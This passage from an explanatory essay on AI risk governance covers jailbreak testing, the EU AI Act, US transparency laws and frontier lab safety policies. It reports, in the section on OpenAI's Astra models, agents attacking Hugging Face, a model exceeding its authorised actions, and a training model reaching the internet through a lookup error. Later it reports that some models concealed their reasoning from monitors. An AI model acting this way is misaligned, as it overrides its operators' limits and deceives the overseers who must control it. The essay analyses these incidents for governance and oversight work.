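Clymer and colleagues define a novice partly as someone with less than $30,000 to spend. FAR.AI's minimum of $14,200 is within that budget, so even a perfect score in FAR.AI's test would not show that a novice couldn't afford a universal jailbreak.

### What the numbers leave out

A hazard that nobody has thought of doesn't appear in an STPA diagram, a set of harmful requests or a formula for expected damage. For example, a developer could test each agent separately and learn nothing about what hundreds of them might do together. Incident reports and outside critics can reveal some of these hazards, but no statistical bound covers the rest.

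Measurements also go out of date, because each estimate describes a particular model, with particular tools, in a particular use. If the retailer lets its assistant change delivery addresses, a year of safe refunds doesn't show whether a thief can redirect a parcel. A model update can matter just as much. Grok 4.5 had none of the universal jailbreaks for biology that the expert had found on Grok 4.3, but it had as many as before, or more, in each of the other subjects. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* notes that safeguards can improve too, so a bad result can also go out of date. The retailer should repeat its tests whenever the developer changes the model or the retailer changes what the assistant can do or is used for.

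Testing the safeguards on an open-weight model, which anyone can download, may be a poor measure of its risk because users can remove them. The developer therefore has to measure what the model can do without safeguards, and it can't repair copies that people already have. The security company F5's *Capability is closing the open-closed gap, security is not* cites a measurement by the research organisation Epoch AI that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months in 2026. If dangerous abilities follow the same pattern, strong safeguards on a closed model may delay misuse by only a few months. That delay can still be valuable if people use it to prepare, for example by repairing software that the next open-weight model could help to attack.

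People can also switch to another model when one refuses. Suppose 100 people ask a well-protected model for help with an attack, and it refuses them all. If 60 give up and 40 get help from a less protected model, the first company's tests will show complete success, but the number of people who get help has fallen by only 60%. For this reason, FAR.AI argues that security depends heavily on the least protected model an attacker can use.

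Switching also distorts the calculation of added risk. Clymer and colleagues compare a world with the new model to a world without it, but the world without it may already contain a competitor's poorly safeguarded model. Two companies with equally poor safeguards could then each correctly show that its own model adds almost no risk, even though withdrawing both models would reduce the risk a great deal.

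## What do AI laws and company safety policies require?

A test can estimate how often a model fails, but someone has to decide whether that rate is low enough. European lawmakers have made part of this decision by banning some uses of AI, but they leave much of the rest to the companies that build the systems. California and New York mainly require developers to publish their own limits. As a result, developers largely set the limits for the most capable models through their own policies.

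### Uses that Europe forbids

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, has banned a short list of practices since February 2025. Police may not use AI to predict that someone will commit a crime solely from a profile of their personality. Companies may not build face-recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting photos from the internet. They also may not use AI to infer people's emotions at work or school, except for medical or safety reasons.

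These bans forbid certain uses of a model without removing its abilities. A general-purpose model that can recognise a sad face in a photograph keeps that ability, but an employer may not use it to monitor its staff's moods. The employer can't defend itself by showing that the software is nearly always right or saves money. In this respect Article 5 resembles the Delaney Clause, the American ban on food additives that cause cancer.

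Some of the bans still require a judgment about risk. The ban on manipulative techniques, for example, applies only to those that cause significant harm or are reasonably likely to, so a regulator has to assess the harm before applying the ban.

Amendments known as the Digital Omnibus, which took effect in July 2026, add bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material. These bans apply from 2 December 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The amendments also postpone the rules for "high-risk" systems. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used for purposes such as hiring or credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into regulated products such as lifts and toys.

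### "In as far as technically feasible"

High-risk systems are legal if their providers manage the risks. The retailer's e-mail assistant is not high-risk, but it would become so if the retailer used it to rank job applicants.

The European Commission's *Article 9*, the official text of the main risk management rule as amended to July 2026, closely follows the three-step method of design, guards and warnings. A tool that ranks applicants might meet it like this:

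| Three-step method | Wording of Article 9 | Example for the hiring tool |
|---|---|---|
| Safer design | "elimination or reduction of risks" through "adequate design and development" | Remove names, photographs and ages before the model reads an application |
| Guards | "adequate mitigation and control measures addressing risks that cannot be eliminated" | Have a recruiter review a sample of rejected applicants |
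| Information | Information for the organisations using the system and, where appropriate, training | Tell employers which kinds of job the provider tested |

The first step is less strict than it appears, because "design and development" could include training a model to refuse certain requests. Engineers would call that a safeguard, since the model still has the underlying ability. The duty also applies only "in as far as technically feasible". The Commission's first draft, from 2021, used the phrase "as far as possible", which European law also uses for medical devices.

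The Act does not directly address whether a provider may leave out a feasible measure because it costs too much. *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* called the draft's approach unworkable and argued that judgments of acceptable risk should take reasonableness and cost into account. The final text is somewhat closer to this position, since Article 9 covers only risks that "may be reasonably mitigated or eliminated" through design, development or technical information. *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* proposes using established principles, including ALARP, to interpret the Act. But ALARP deliberately gives safety more weight than cost, and nothing in Article 9 does so as clearly.

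The word "reasonably" also creates a gap. Suppose the hiring tool sometimes ranks people unfairly for reasons nobody can find, and no design change or warning would help. Article 9, read literally, does not cover that risk, even though a decision to withdraw the tool matters most for risks of this kind. A court might well avoid this result, because the same article requires the system's overall residual risk to be acceptable.

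A provider has to judge the residual risk from each hazard and from all of them together. If a system has ten independent hazards, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing serious harm in a year, the chance that at least one does so is about 1 in 100. A provider that looked at the hazards one at a time could accept all ten without noticing the combined risk.

Article 9 allows for some failures to remain. Providers must test their systems against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds", and the thresholds would not need to be probabilistic if the law required that a system never fail. Providers must set these thresholds before testing, so they can't choose a pass mark to fit the result.

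The Act sets no numerical limit for acceptable risk. It requires residual risk to be "judged to be acceptable" without specifying who judges. The provider initially makes that judgment, and for most uses in hiring or credit, no outside body has to approve it before the system goes on sale. Technical standards are supposed to supply more detail, but the standards bodies were late in producing them, which was one of the Commission's reasons for postponing the rules.

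### A margin for what the tests miss

The Act treats the most capable general-purpose models separately because they can cause harm on a large scale, whatever product they are used in. Their developers can follow a voluntary Code of Practice, published in 2025, to show that they comply. Under the Code, a developer sets criteria for acceptable risk in advance, assesses each model against them, and goes ahead only if it finds the risk acceptable.

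The comparison has to include a safety margin, which Ziosi and colleagues say should allow for three possibilities. The model may become more capable after the assessment, for instance because people find better ways to use it. The testers may have missed some of what it can already do. And people may bypass or disable the safeguards.

In a made-up example, a developer decides that a model needs strict safeguards if it scores 60% on a test of laboratory problem-solving. A new model scores 50%. But in the months after earlier models were released, users found tricks that raised their scores by about 8 points, and outside testers typically got 5 points more than the developer's own staff. Together these make a margin of 13 points, which lowers the threshold to 47%, so the developer should treat the new model as needing strict safeguards.

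According to Ziosi and colleagues, the Code lets developers choose how to express a risk estimate. They may give a range of probabilities and a range of damage in euros, or just a word such as "moderate". Readers can check the numerical ranges against later events, but it is hard to see what would prove "moderate" wrong. There is a reason to allow words, since nobody has a good way to put a number on some of these risks, and a false number could mislead people more than a vague word.

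OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, shows how one company meets these requirements. OpenAI says it won't deploy a model whose residual risk exceeds acceptable levels unless it adds enough protection. It also says it has applied a safety margin, for example by treating models as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule this out, even without direct evidence. The document does not state an acceptable probability of any harm.

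The Code extended the range of risks that OpenAI has to address. In 2025 the company had dropped persuasion from its main safety policy, saying that many of the problems needed system-level or societal solutions. The Code covers harmful manipulation, so OpenAI's 2026 document does too, but the company calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory". The document describes three levels of danger each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control over a model, but none for manipulation. OpenAI thinks monitoring after release may handle that risk better than testing beforehand.

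### American laws about publishing limits

The federal guidance from NIST is voluntary. It warns against trying to eliminate risk entirely and calls for work to stop where a risk is unacceptable, but it deliberately does not prescribe how much risk an organisation should tolerate.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, is binding but doesn't set an acceptable level of risk. Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, what they do about it, and how they check that their measures work. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. This definition determines which risks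 the framework must cover, but it doesn't limit how probable they may be.

New York came closer to setting a limit. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have prohibited developers from deploying a model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after the legislature agreed to amend it along the lines of California's law, and the amended text dropped the prohibition. From January 2027, the law mainly requires developers to publish a framework, follow it and report incidents.

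The deleted sentence would have worked much like "reasonably practicable" in British law. Courts would have decided what was unreasonable after an accident, and developers would have had little idea beforehand what they would decide. This uncertainty is a fair objection, though British employers have faced it since the Coal Board case.

A publication law has some force because a state can fine a developer for breaking its own published promises. But a precise promise is easier to break than a vague one, and the laws do not reward developers for being precise. A state can enforce "we will not release a model if testers find a universal jailbreak within 100 hours" much more easily than a promise of "appropriate safeguards."

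### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

A risk threshold limits how probable a harm of a given severity may be. Ziosi and colleagues note that in American aviation, failures that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and land safely should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. AI developers mostly use capability thresholds instead, which describe something a model can do, such as helping a novice make a known chemical weapon. A model that reaches one needs stronger protection.

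The same model can pose very different risks depending on how it is released. Suppose that without safeguards it gives someone who wants to make a weapon a 5% chance of success. The developer could add safeguards that cut this to 2% and offer the model to the public. If 20 people a year try, the expected number of successful attempts is 0.4 a year. Or the developer could give the unprotected model to 500 vetted laboratories. If someone tries only once a century across all of them, the expected number is 0.0005 a year, which is 800 times lower. A risk threshold of 0.001 a year would allow the second release and forbid the first, but both releases would fall on the same side of a capability threshold because the model is the same.

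Developers have good reason to prefer capability thresholds, because they can test what a model does before releasing it, whereas the figure of 20 people a year is a guess. OpenAI, for instance, sets thresholds only for dangers whose underlying capabilities it can measure. A capability threshold also gives an early warning, since a model has to be able to help with an attack before anyone can use it for one.

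Ziosi and colleagues object that a capability mostly shows that a harm is possible. Without an estimate of who might cause the harm and how, a developer cannot easily explain why it chose one set of safeguards over a cheaper or stricter one. Capability thresholds also work poorly for some harms. A hiring model can discriminate without doing well on difficult tests, so a performance threshold would not reveal the problem.

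OpenAI's 2026 document calls its three levels "risk tiers", but most of the text under each describes what a model can do. The highest tier for cyberattacks, for example, is a model that can attack well-defended targets when given only a general goal. Assessing the risk would also require knowing who can use the model and what barriers they face.

### What OpenAI counts as enough protection

OpenAI's main safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), covers "severe harm", meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An accident that killed 500 people would count as a catastrophe under California's law but would not meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm.

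OpenAI's policy has two capability thresholds. A model at the "High" level significantly increases an existing danger, for example by helping a novice create a known biological threat. OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it releases such a model. A model at the "Critical" level creates a new kind of danger, such as a novel biological agent comparable to the most dangerous known pathogens. OpenAI must have safeguards in place even while it is developing a model at this level.

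At both levels, the safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI's staff write a report that lists the ways the harm could happen, the safeguards against each, how well those safeguards work and what risk remains. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI's leaders, reviews the report and makes a recommendation. Top management decides, and a board committee oversees the decision.

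*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the blog ailabwatch, calls this standard "super vague", since anyone would want a risk sufficiently minimised, whatever the level of danger. The standard is vague, but the criticism is unfair to the procedure, which is fairly specific and would expose an untested safeguard. However, the procedure doesn't specify a result that would oblige OpenAI to say no. Outsiders can tell when an estimate exceeds HSE's limit of 1 in 10,000 a year for members of the public, even if that limit is too high or too low.

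Most of the safeguards that OpenAI lists reduce risk rather than eliminate it. To argue that a model is safe from malicious users, staff may claim that it refuses harmful requests, that monitors will catch offenders in time, or that only trustworthy people have access. For a model that misbehaves on its own, they may also claim that it cannot do the harm because its designers have given it no means of doing it, which is closer to elimination.

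OpenAI generally does not try to remove a model's dangerous abilities, because it wants to keep their benefits. Knowledge of software flaws, for example, helps people repair them as well as exploit them. According to OpenAI's policy, "reducing risk generally does not require reducing capability". But leaving these abilities in place means OpenAI must maintain safeguards for as long as the model is in use and prevent anyone from stealing a copy.

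The policy also lets OpenAI lower its own requirements if another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and conclude that lowering its requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and remain more protective than the other developer. The reasoning is that strict safeguards achieve little if an attacker can switch models, but the danger is that OpenAI's standard then depends partly on what its least careful rival does.

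### Astra reaches the Critical level

The 2025 policy seemed to set a firm rule for the Critical level. OpenAI would "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards and security controls that met a Critical standard. The case of a model called Astra tested this rule in the summer of 2026.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. Safety margins are meant to make companies act on this kind of suspicion. If OpenAI had waited for proof, it would have been developing a Critical model under rules written for a weaker one.

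OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) followed on 18 August. It justified stronger protection during training by citing the evidence about Astra and the July incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the software platform Hugging Face. For two weeks, OpenAI had paused one kind of training on its latest models intended for release while it strengthened its research systems and extended its monitoring. Its largest planned training run of that kind was still on hold. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) put the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20%.

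OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, that its Astra model had reached the Critical level. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI began releasing the model that month with stronger safeguards.

The rule slowed OpenAI down but didn't stop it for long. It required OpenAI to write a standard before proceeding with a Critical model, and OpenAI decided what the standard should contain. It didn't treat such a model as too dangerous to build or sell. In 2025 the company had said it expected to revise the policy before any of its models got this far, and Constantin reported in August that it was rewriting it. A company that changes its rules while deciding about a particular model may have learned something, or it may be fitting the rules to the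 model, and outsiders can't easily tell which.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, Anthropic promised that if a model became more dangerous than the company's safeguards could handle, it would pause the model's development until the safeguards caught up.

A new version of Anthropic's safety policy took effect on 24 February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company no longer promises to pause development if it lacks a significant lead over a competitor. It instead publishes a plan for improving its safety measures and regular reports on the risks of its models. Outsiders may learn more about the remaining risk from these reports than they could from the earlier policy, but a high risk estimate doesn't automatically stop a model's development or release.

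Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world might be less safe. This could be true. A developer that stops training also loses some of its ability to study the most capable models and to influence how others handle them.

Every developer can make this argument, which weakens it. If three companies are about level, none has a significant lead, so none has to pause, even if all three would prefer that everyone did. The exception also applies when competition is closest, which is when managers feel the most pressure to skimp on safety. A law could solve this problem by binding all three at once, but neither California's law nor New York's is designed to.

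### The same word for different rules

Ziosi and colleagues criticize developers for applying their thresholds inconsistently, even when they worry about similar dangers. Under Meta's 2025 policy, if a model crossed a threshold, Meta would not release it or would stop developing it. The policy described possible mitigations only in general terms. OpenAI and Anthropic instead set a series of thresholds, each requiring stricter safeguards than the last. Crossing a threshold could therefore lead one company to cancel a product and another to add a filter.

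They also found that companies often leave out the safety margins that regulators' documents call for. Without a margin, a model that scores just below a threshold gets only the ordinary safeguards, although the test may have understated its abilities. In aviation, by contrast, a government agency sets the acceptable rate of catastrophic failures, so manufacturers can't choose their own.

Companies also measure added risk against different baselines. Some compare a new model with what people could do without AI, and others with their own previous model or a competitor's. Comparing each model with the previous one can hide a steady increase in risk. If a developer considers a 5% increase acceptable and every release adds 5%, the risk will have risen by 63% after ten releases.

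OpenAI partly avoids this by using a fixed baseline. Its High threshold for biology depends on how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021, so earlier AI models don't make a new one look harmless. But when the Safety Advisory Group judges whether the safeguards are sufficient, it also considers the risk from other companies' models, a baseline that changes over time.

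Differences between companies' policies aren't necessarily bad, since nobody knows which policy works best and a uniform one written in 2023 might have locked in early mistakes. But the public can't learn much from these differences unless companies describe their decisions in comparable terms. Ziosi and colleagues also point out that, under these policies, companies mostly assess each danger separately and rarely explain how to combine the assessments. Article 9 requires providers of high-risk systems to judge the overall risk, but for the most capable models it is often unclear whether one unacceptable risk should block a release if all the others are low.

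### Why OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October 2026, but shelved it. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do in internal tests. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, OpenAI gives a more general reason, which is that it holds back models when it needs more time to meet its safety standards.

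If the report is right, the decision depended on what the model tended to do. OpenAI had already released Astra even though it had reached the highest capability threshold for cyberattacks, so that threshold alone could not have distinguished the two models. OpenAI now requires stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training, and a safety review before a model moves from research to employee use and again before public release. It has also introduced safety cases. The company says these requirements slow its releases but give it more confidence to proceed.

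Some of the new measures try to block a route to harm rather than monitor it. OpenAI believes developers should currently train their most capable models without live internet access, and it has separated its training computers from the internet in several ways. If this separation holds, it would protect outsiders even from a model whose intentions nobody understood.

According to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report by IT之家 on OpenAI's disclosure, a model in training gained limited access to the internet on 20 September by exploiting an error in the system that looks up internet addresses. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. It has since built a "Control Room" that can stop a research model from producing further output within 35 seconds of an order. This limits how long a runaway model can act once a person or monitor has noticed the problem and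 given the order.

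## When is managing a risk not enough?

OpenAI's Control Room can stop a research model within 35 seconds of an order, but that doesn't undo what the model has already done. Risk management generally works by trying something, watching for problems and correcting them. Its critics point to harms that nobody can correct, harms that no benefit seems to justify, and risks that one group accepts on behalf of another. They also doubt that people will keep watching carefully after a long period without problems.

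### Harm without a limit

If one possible outcome of a decision is infinitely bad, the expected harm is infinite however unlikely that outcome is, and the other outcomes make no difference to the result. Feakins and colleagues see this problem in risk assessments that include human extinction. They respond with the principle that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which would let a developer release a model once further precautions became grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk.

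That answer fails if the harm really is infinite. Removing even a one-in-a-trillion chance of an infinite harm has infinite value, so no finite sacrifice could be disproportionate. The developer would have to take every precaution, including never releasing the model. But withholding the model might also carry a tiny chance of extinction, for example if the model would have helped stop a pandemic. Both choices then have an infinite expected loss, and the calculation can't rank them.

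A very large but finite severity makes the calculation possible. The table below uses the British figure of about £2 million for preventing a death, a disproportion factor of 10, and 8 billion deaths:

| Estimated probability | Value of eliminating the risk | Most that ALARP would require |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | £16 million | £160 million |
| 1 in a million | £16 billion | £160 billion |
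| 1 in 10,000 | £1.6 trillion | £16 trillion |

A large AI company could afford the first amount, while the last is about five times Britain's yearly economic output. No existing test can show a developer which row applies. The £2 million figure is also doubtful here, because it comes from what people will pay to reduce ordinary risks to themselves. The losses from a precaution may be just as uncertain. Withholding a model might only reduce its developer's revenue, or it might deprive patients of a new medicine.

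ALARP is still useful because it puts the burden of proof on the owner of the risk. The Coal Board lost its case because it had never compared the risk with the cost of reducing it. A developer that can estimate neither the risk nor the cost can't prove that another precaution would be grossly disproportionate, so on a strict reading it would have to take the precaution.

Some American regulators already do something similar. Kaminski (2023), in *Regulating the Risks of AI*, notes that the FDA and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission keep new medicines and reactors off the market until they consider the products safe enough. She calls these rules precautionary, meaning that regulators try to prevent serious harm without waiting for scientists to settle how likely it is. If ALARP is applied to extinction in this way, it becomes a licensing rule and is no longer a way to balance costs.

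In Breakthrough Journal, two long-standing critics of environmental alarm argue that extinction is the wrong standard and that plausible catastrophes deserve more attention. They want analysts to examine the steps that would lead to a catastrophe and the assumptions behind any probability assigned to it. They discuss a 2025 study by the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, that tried to rule out ways AI could cause extinction. It ruled out nuclear war, but only because the world has too few usable warheads to kill everyone. A nuclear war could still kill hundreds of millions of people, perhaps billions.

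This removes the infinity, but a catastrophe can be finite and still permanent. Risk management depends on being able to correct mistakes. A developer can withdraw a flawed model that runs only on its own computers, but it can't recall copies of weights it has published. This is a good reason to take reversible steps first, such as releasing a model to a few hundred users before a few million. The argument requires no estimate of the chance of extinction, although it leaves open when, if ever, to take the irreversible step.

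A trial period also helps only if people can recognise problems. In November 2026, Business Standard, citing Axios, reported that some unreleased models had shown signs of concealing their reasoning or giving misleading explanations that satisfied human monitors. The sources were anonymous, so outsiders can't check the claim. If it is true, a trial with no visible problems would be weaker evidence of safety than it appears.

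### Harms that benefits should not outweigh

Imagine that a company uses an AI tool to screen 10,000 qualified job applicants. Its recruiters used to reject 10% of such people by mistake. The tool mistakenly rejects only 5% of most applicants, but it rejects half of the 200 who once took time off for a serious illness:

| | Recruiters' mistakes | Tool's mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 9,800 other applicants | 980 | 490 |
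| 200 applicants who had been ill | 20 | 100 |
| Total | 1,000 | 590 |

Anyone who looks only at the total will conclude that the tool is an improvement. Kaminski warns that risk regulation encourages this conclusion because it focuses on populations rather than individuals. A benefit to many people can hide a grave harm to a few, and an analysis based on the average person can overlook everyone who differs from it. Harms that are hard to measure also tend to get less attention. For example, a regulator can set a limit for a toxic chemical more easily than for unfairness.

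The digital rights organisation Access Now goes further in *The EU should regulate AI on the basis of rights, not risks*, written before the European Commission proposed the AI Act. It calls rights "non-negotiable" and argues that companies should not weigh people's rights against their own interests, partly because companies have a reason to play down the risks. In its view, some uses of AI, such as software that guesses people's gender from their faces, violate rights in ways that no safeguard can fix.

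In *The Pitfalls of the European Union's Risk-Based Approach to Digital Rulemaking*, Leufer and Hidvegi compare the AI Act with the GDPR, the EU's earlier data protection law, which gives people rights over how others use their data. They argue that the shift from rights to risks makes the AI Act less able to protect human rights. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) similarly describes the Act's acceptance of residual risk as "the idiom of product safety, not a bill of rights", though more to explain the law than to condemn it.

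Lawmakers can combine approaches, as the AI Act does by banning some uses and requiring risk management for others. Access Now also sees a possible role for risk assessment, if an assessment of the system's effect on human rights comes first.

Many rights also allow some balancing. European human rights law forbids torture without exception but lets a state interfere with privacy if the interference is lawful and proportionate to a legitimate aim. *Illusion of Rights-Based AI Regulation* (2025) argues that rights in EU digital law already serve mainly to manage risks and balance interests.

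Combining bans with risk management works best when lawmakers can name a harmful use in advance and agree to forbid it completely. EU lawmakers could not agree to do this for live facial recognition by police. Smuha and Yeung (2025) report in *The European Union's AI Act* that the European Parliament wanted an unconditional ban, but the final law makes exceptions, such as to search for crime victims or prevent a terrorist attack. They fear that once the cameras are in place, officials will find other uses for them.

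A ban on certain uses wouldn't help the applicants who had been ill, because screening job applicants is a permitted use. They would need discrimination law, which can give them a claim against the employer even if the tool's provider has judged the residual risk acceptable. Kaminski points out that risk regulation usually doesn't compensate people who are hurt when it fails. Moffatt, for example, recovered money from Air Canada through a tribunal, which the airline's own risk assessment could not have replaced. Without lawsuits, risk regulation also loses a source of feedback, because they can reveal harms that companies and regulators have missed.

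The IACL-AIDC Blog's *The EU AI Act* notes that product rules apply before anything goes wrong, whereas lawyers can usually deal with a rights violation only afterwards. Even then, the victims may not know they have a claim. The AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of many important decisions, but an explanation of one rejection wouldn't tell an applicant that 99 others with a similar history were rejected too.

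In this example, the critics are right that the employer shouldn't offset 80 extra wrongful rejections in one group with 490 fewer in the other. That doesn't mean the employer must avoid every mistake. It could send applicants with career gaps to a recruiter and keep the tool for the rest. That would reduce the expected number of mistakes to 510, with neither group worse off than before.

### Who accepts the risk and who bears it

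Smuha and Yeung also question whether AI providers should decide which risks are acceptable, since the people who would suffer the harm might judge them very differently. In a simplified version of the retailer's decision, the assistant saves 50,000 euros a year in wages but has a 1% chance each year of leaking the records of 10,000 customers, which would cost each of them 200 euros on average. The expected loss is 20,000 euros a year, so the assistant appears to produce a net benefit of 30,000 euros. But the retailer keeps all the savings, while the customers bear the expected loss without having been asked whether they accept the risk.

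In *The Ethics of Risk* (2013) and earlier work, the Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson rejects simply adding up everyone's gains and losses, because that could justify putting a few people in serious danger whenever enough others gained a little. But he also recognises that requiring everyone's consent would give each person a veto and make ordinary life impossible, since nobody could drive to work unless every pedestrian along the way agreed first.

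Hansson starts instead from a right not to have other people put us at risk. Others may override this right if the risk is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to our advantage. Driving can meet this test because, although drivers endanger one another, most people benefit from travel and ambulances.

The retailer passes this test for some customers but not for others. A regular customer gets faster answers in return for a small risk to her data. Someone who bought one coat seven years ago bears the same risk and gets nothing. Asking customers to tick a consent box would not solve the problem, because they can't judge a risk that the retailer itself can only guess at.

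The retailer could keep the assistant and make the arrangement fairer by deleting old records, letting customers deal with a clerk instead, and promising to compensate anyone whose data leaks. If its estimates are right, it could cover customers' losses in full and still expect to be 30,000 euros better off each year. If it refuses to cover them, customers have good reason to doubt either its estimates or its concern for them.

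Such remedies can't reach everyone the most capable models might endanger. If someone used a model to start a pandemic, many of the victims would never have heard of the company that built the model, and the company could not compensate them all. Nobody can ask billions of people individually, so the nearest thing to consent is a decision by governments that answer to them.

On 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to develop a common framework for managing AI risks within a year, including independent oversight of advanced models. Business Standard reports that he also warned of power passing from states to a few companies and individuals. A common framework would give the people at risk some say through their governments, though this would be an imperfect kind of consent because many governments don't answer to their people.

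### How a warning becomes normal

Even people who choose a sensible limit may gradually stop keeping to it. The sociologist Diane Vaughan describes this process in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven, after hot gas escaped past the rubber seals, called O-rings, in a joint of one of its booster rockets.

In the original design, hot gas was not supposed to reach the O-rings. Engineers first found damage to one after a flight in 1981. They analysed it, decided the seal had enough margin, and approved further flights. When the damage recurred, they could point to the earlier flights as evidence that it was acceptable. Vaughan calls this the normalisation of deviance. In her account, the people involved mostly followed the rules, and each decision seemed reasonable given the one before.

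The evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against flying because of the cold, which stiffens rubber. NASA managers challenged the evidence, and Thiokol's managers withdrew the advice. By then, shuttles had completed 24 flights without losing a crew. Under the 3/n rule for tests with no failures, that record was compatible with a failure rate of up to about one in eight.

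AI developers could drift in the same way. Breakthrough Journal points out that the attack on Hugging Face happened while OpenAI was testing models with their usual safeguards switched off, in a poorly secured sandbox. It compares such tests to flights that push a prototype aircraft to its limits. That explanation is fair, and developers should learn from tests. But engineers also had an explanation for each damaged O-ring, so a developer should count how often it has needed to explain an incident.

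Fixed limits are one defence, because people can notice when they have moved them. If the retailer decides in advance to suspend automatic refunds after three wrongful payments in a week, a manager who wants to continue has to overrule a written decision. NASA placed a formal constraint on further launches after serious damage to an O-ring in 1985, but the manager of the booster project repeatedly waived it. The power to waive a limit should therefore belong to someone who doesn't have a schedule to meet.

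Another defence is outside review. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute argues that AI companies lack the independence to manage these risks alone. It cites the legal scholar Kenneth Bamberger, who found that a company's routines can filter out the information about risk that regulators want it to notice. Other scholars reply that only the companies have enough expertise and money to manage the risks. The essay accepts that regulators need the companies' help, but doesn't accept that this help is enough.

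There is some evidence that outside checks make products safer. Smuha and Yeung cite a study by Derek Larson and Sara Jordan, who compared toy recalls in the United States, where an independent body must check toys, with those in the EU, where manufacturers can certify their own. Over two years, recalls were 9 to 20 times more frequent in the EU. Some of that gap may reflect how hard the authorities looked, since a dangerous toy is recalled only if someone finds it. But earlier studies also found more worker injuries where companies assessed themselves.

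Outside reviewers can lose their independence too. AI providers that want a certificate pay the body that issues it. Thiokol was a separate company from NASA, but it changed its advice when NASA, its customer, objected.

### Is "safe general-purpose AI" a contradiction?

Dobbe doubts that better limits and reviewers would be enough, because he thinks developers have chosen the wrong kind of system for many critical uses. He calls "safe general-purpose AI" an oxymoron because safety depends on how and where people use a system. To make a system safe, engineers have to start from a particular use and work out what each part must do. They can't do this for a general-purpose model, because it has no particular use.

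Dobbe also has a practical argument. A model meant to do everything is too complex for anyone to analyse fully. The company that trains it may be far removed from the doctors or pilots who understand the work. When organisations build on such a model, these experts lose some control over systems they depend on.

The argument about context is sound, but the word "oxymoron" overstates it. If only a complete system can be safe, a general-purpose model on its own is neither safe nor unsafe, and it could still be part of a safe system. Dobbe's own example of airlines coping with imperfect weather forecasts supports this. His argument does rule out certifying a model as safe for every use.

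His practical argument is more persuasive. A hospital might want a warning whenever a doctor prescribes two drugs that are dangerous together. With 1,000 drugs there are 499,500 pairs, so pharmacists can list the dangerous ones and a programmer can test every pair. Nobody could test a language model on every way of describing a prescription.

But a list would miss a herbal remedy that the doctor mentions only in her notes, while a language model might catch it. The hospital could use both, as long as the model can add warnings but never remove one. The hospital would still have to limit false warnings, because doctors who see too many will start to ignore them, as the Therac-25's operators did.

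That machine also shows that narrow software can kill people. Smuha and Yeung note that even traditional rule-based systems can pose risks to society as a whole. Analysing a simpler system is easier but still necessary.

### What refusal costs

Rejecting an AI system can be the riskier choice, because people may keep using something worse. Kaminski notes that regulating one risk can increase another that takes its place. If human drivers killed 2,000 people a year and automated cars would kill 1,000, a regulator that waited for automated cars that killed no one would allow 1,000 additional deaths each year.

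Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made a similar point in November 2026. According to Business Standard, he thought that letting AI work more independently in areas such as driving and drug discovery could save time and potentially lives, but that its independence might need limits in other areas, such as helping to develop more capable versions of itself. Anthropic sells AI systems, so regulators should ask for independent evidence of the benefits.

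Reducing the total harm may not be enough, because the remaining harm may fall on different people. Few people would have reason to object to automated cars that made everyone safer. But if the cars often failed to recognise wheelchairs, wheelchair users could be in greater danger than before while everyone else benefited. The regulator would have the same reason to object as with the hiring tool, although it might only need to require a repair.

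The comparison also depends on which alternatives people consider. Kaminski uses the legal scholar Jessica Eaglin's term "techno-correctionist" for an approach in which people try to fix a technology so they can use it, without first asking whether they should. A hospital may decide that a language model is safer than one overworked nurse, but it should also find out what a second nurse would cost.

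### Restrict, accept or withdraw

The retailer can decide separately for each of the assistant's tasks whether to accept the remaining risk. It can accept the risk for questions about delivery dates, because most errors will be minor and easy to correct, and the customers who bear the risk also get faster answers.

Refunds need the payment limits and the warehouse scan. The remaining losses are mostly small, and most fall on the retailer, which chose to take the risk.

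The assistant doesn't need the full customer list to answer e-mails, so it should not have access to the list. If a later task required the list and the retailer could not tolerate the remaining risk, the retailer should follow the NCSC's advice and do that task without a language model.

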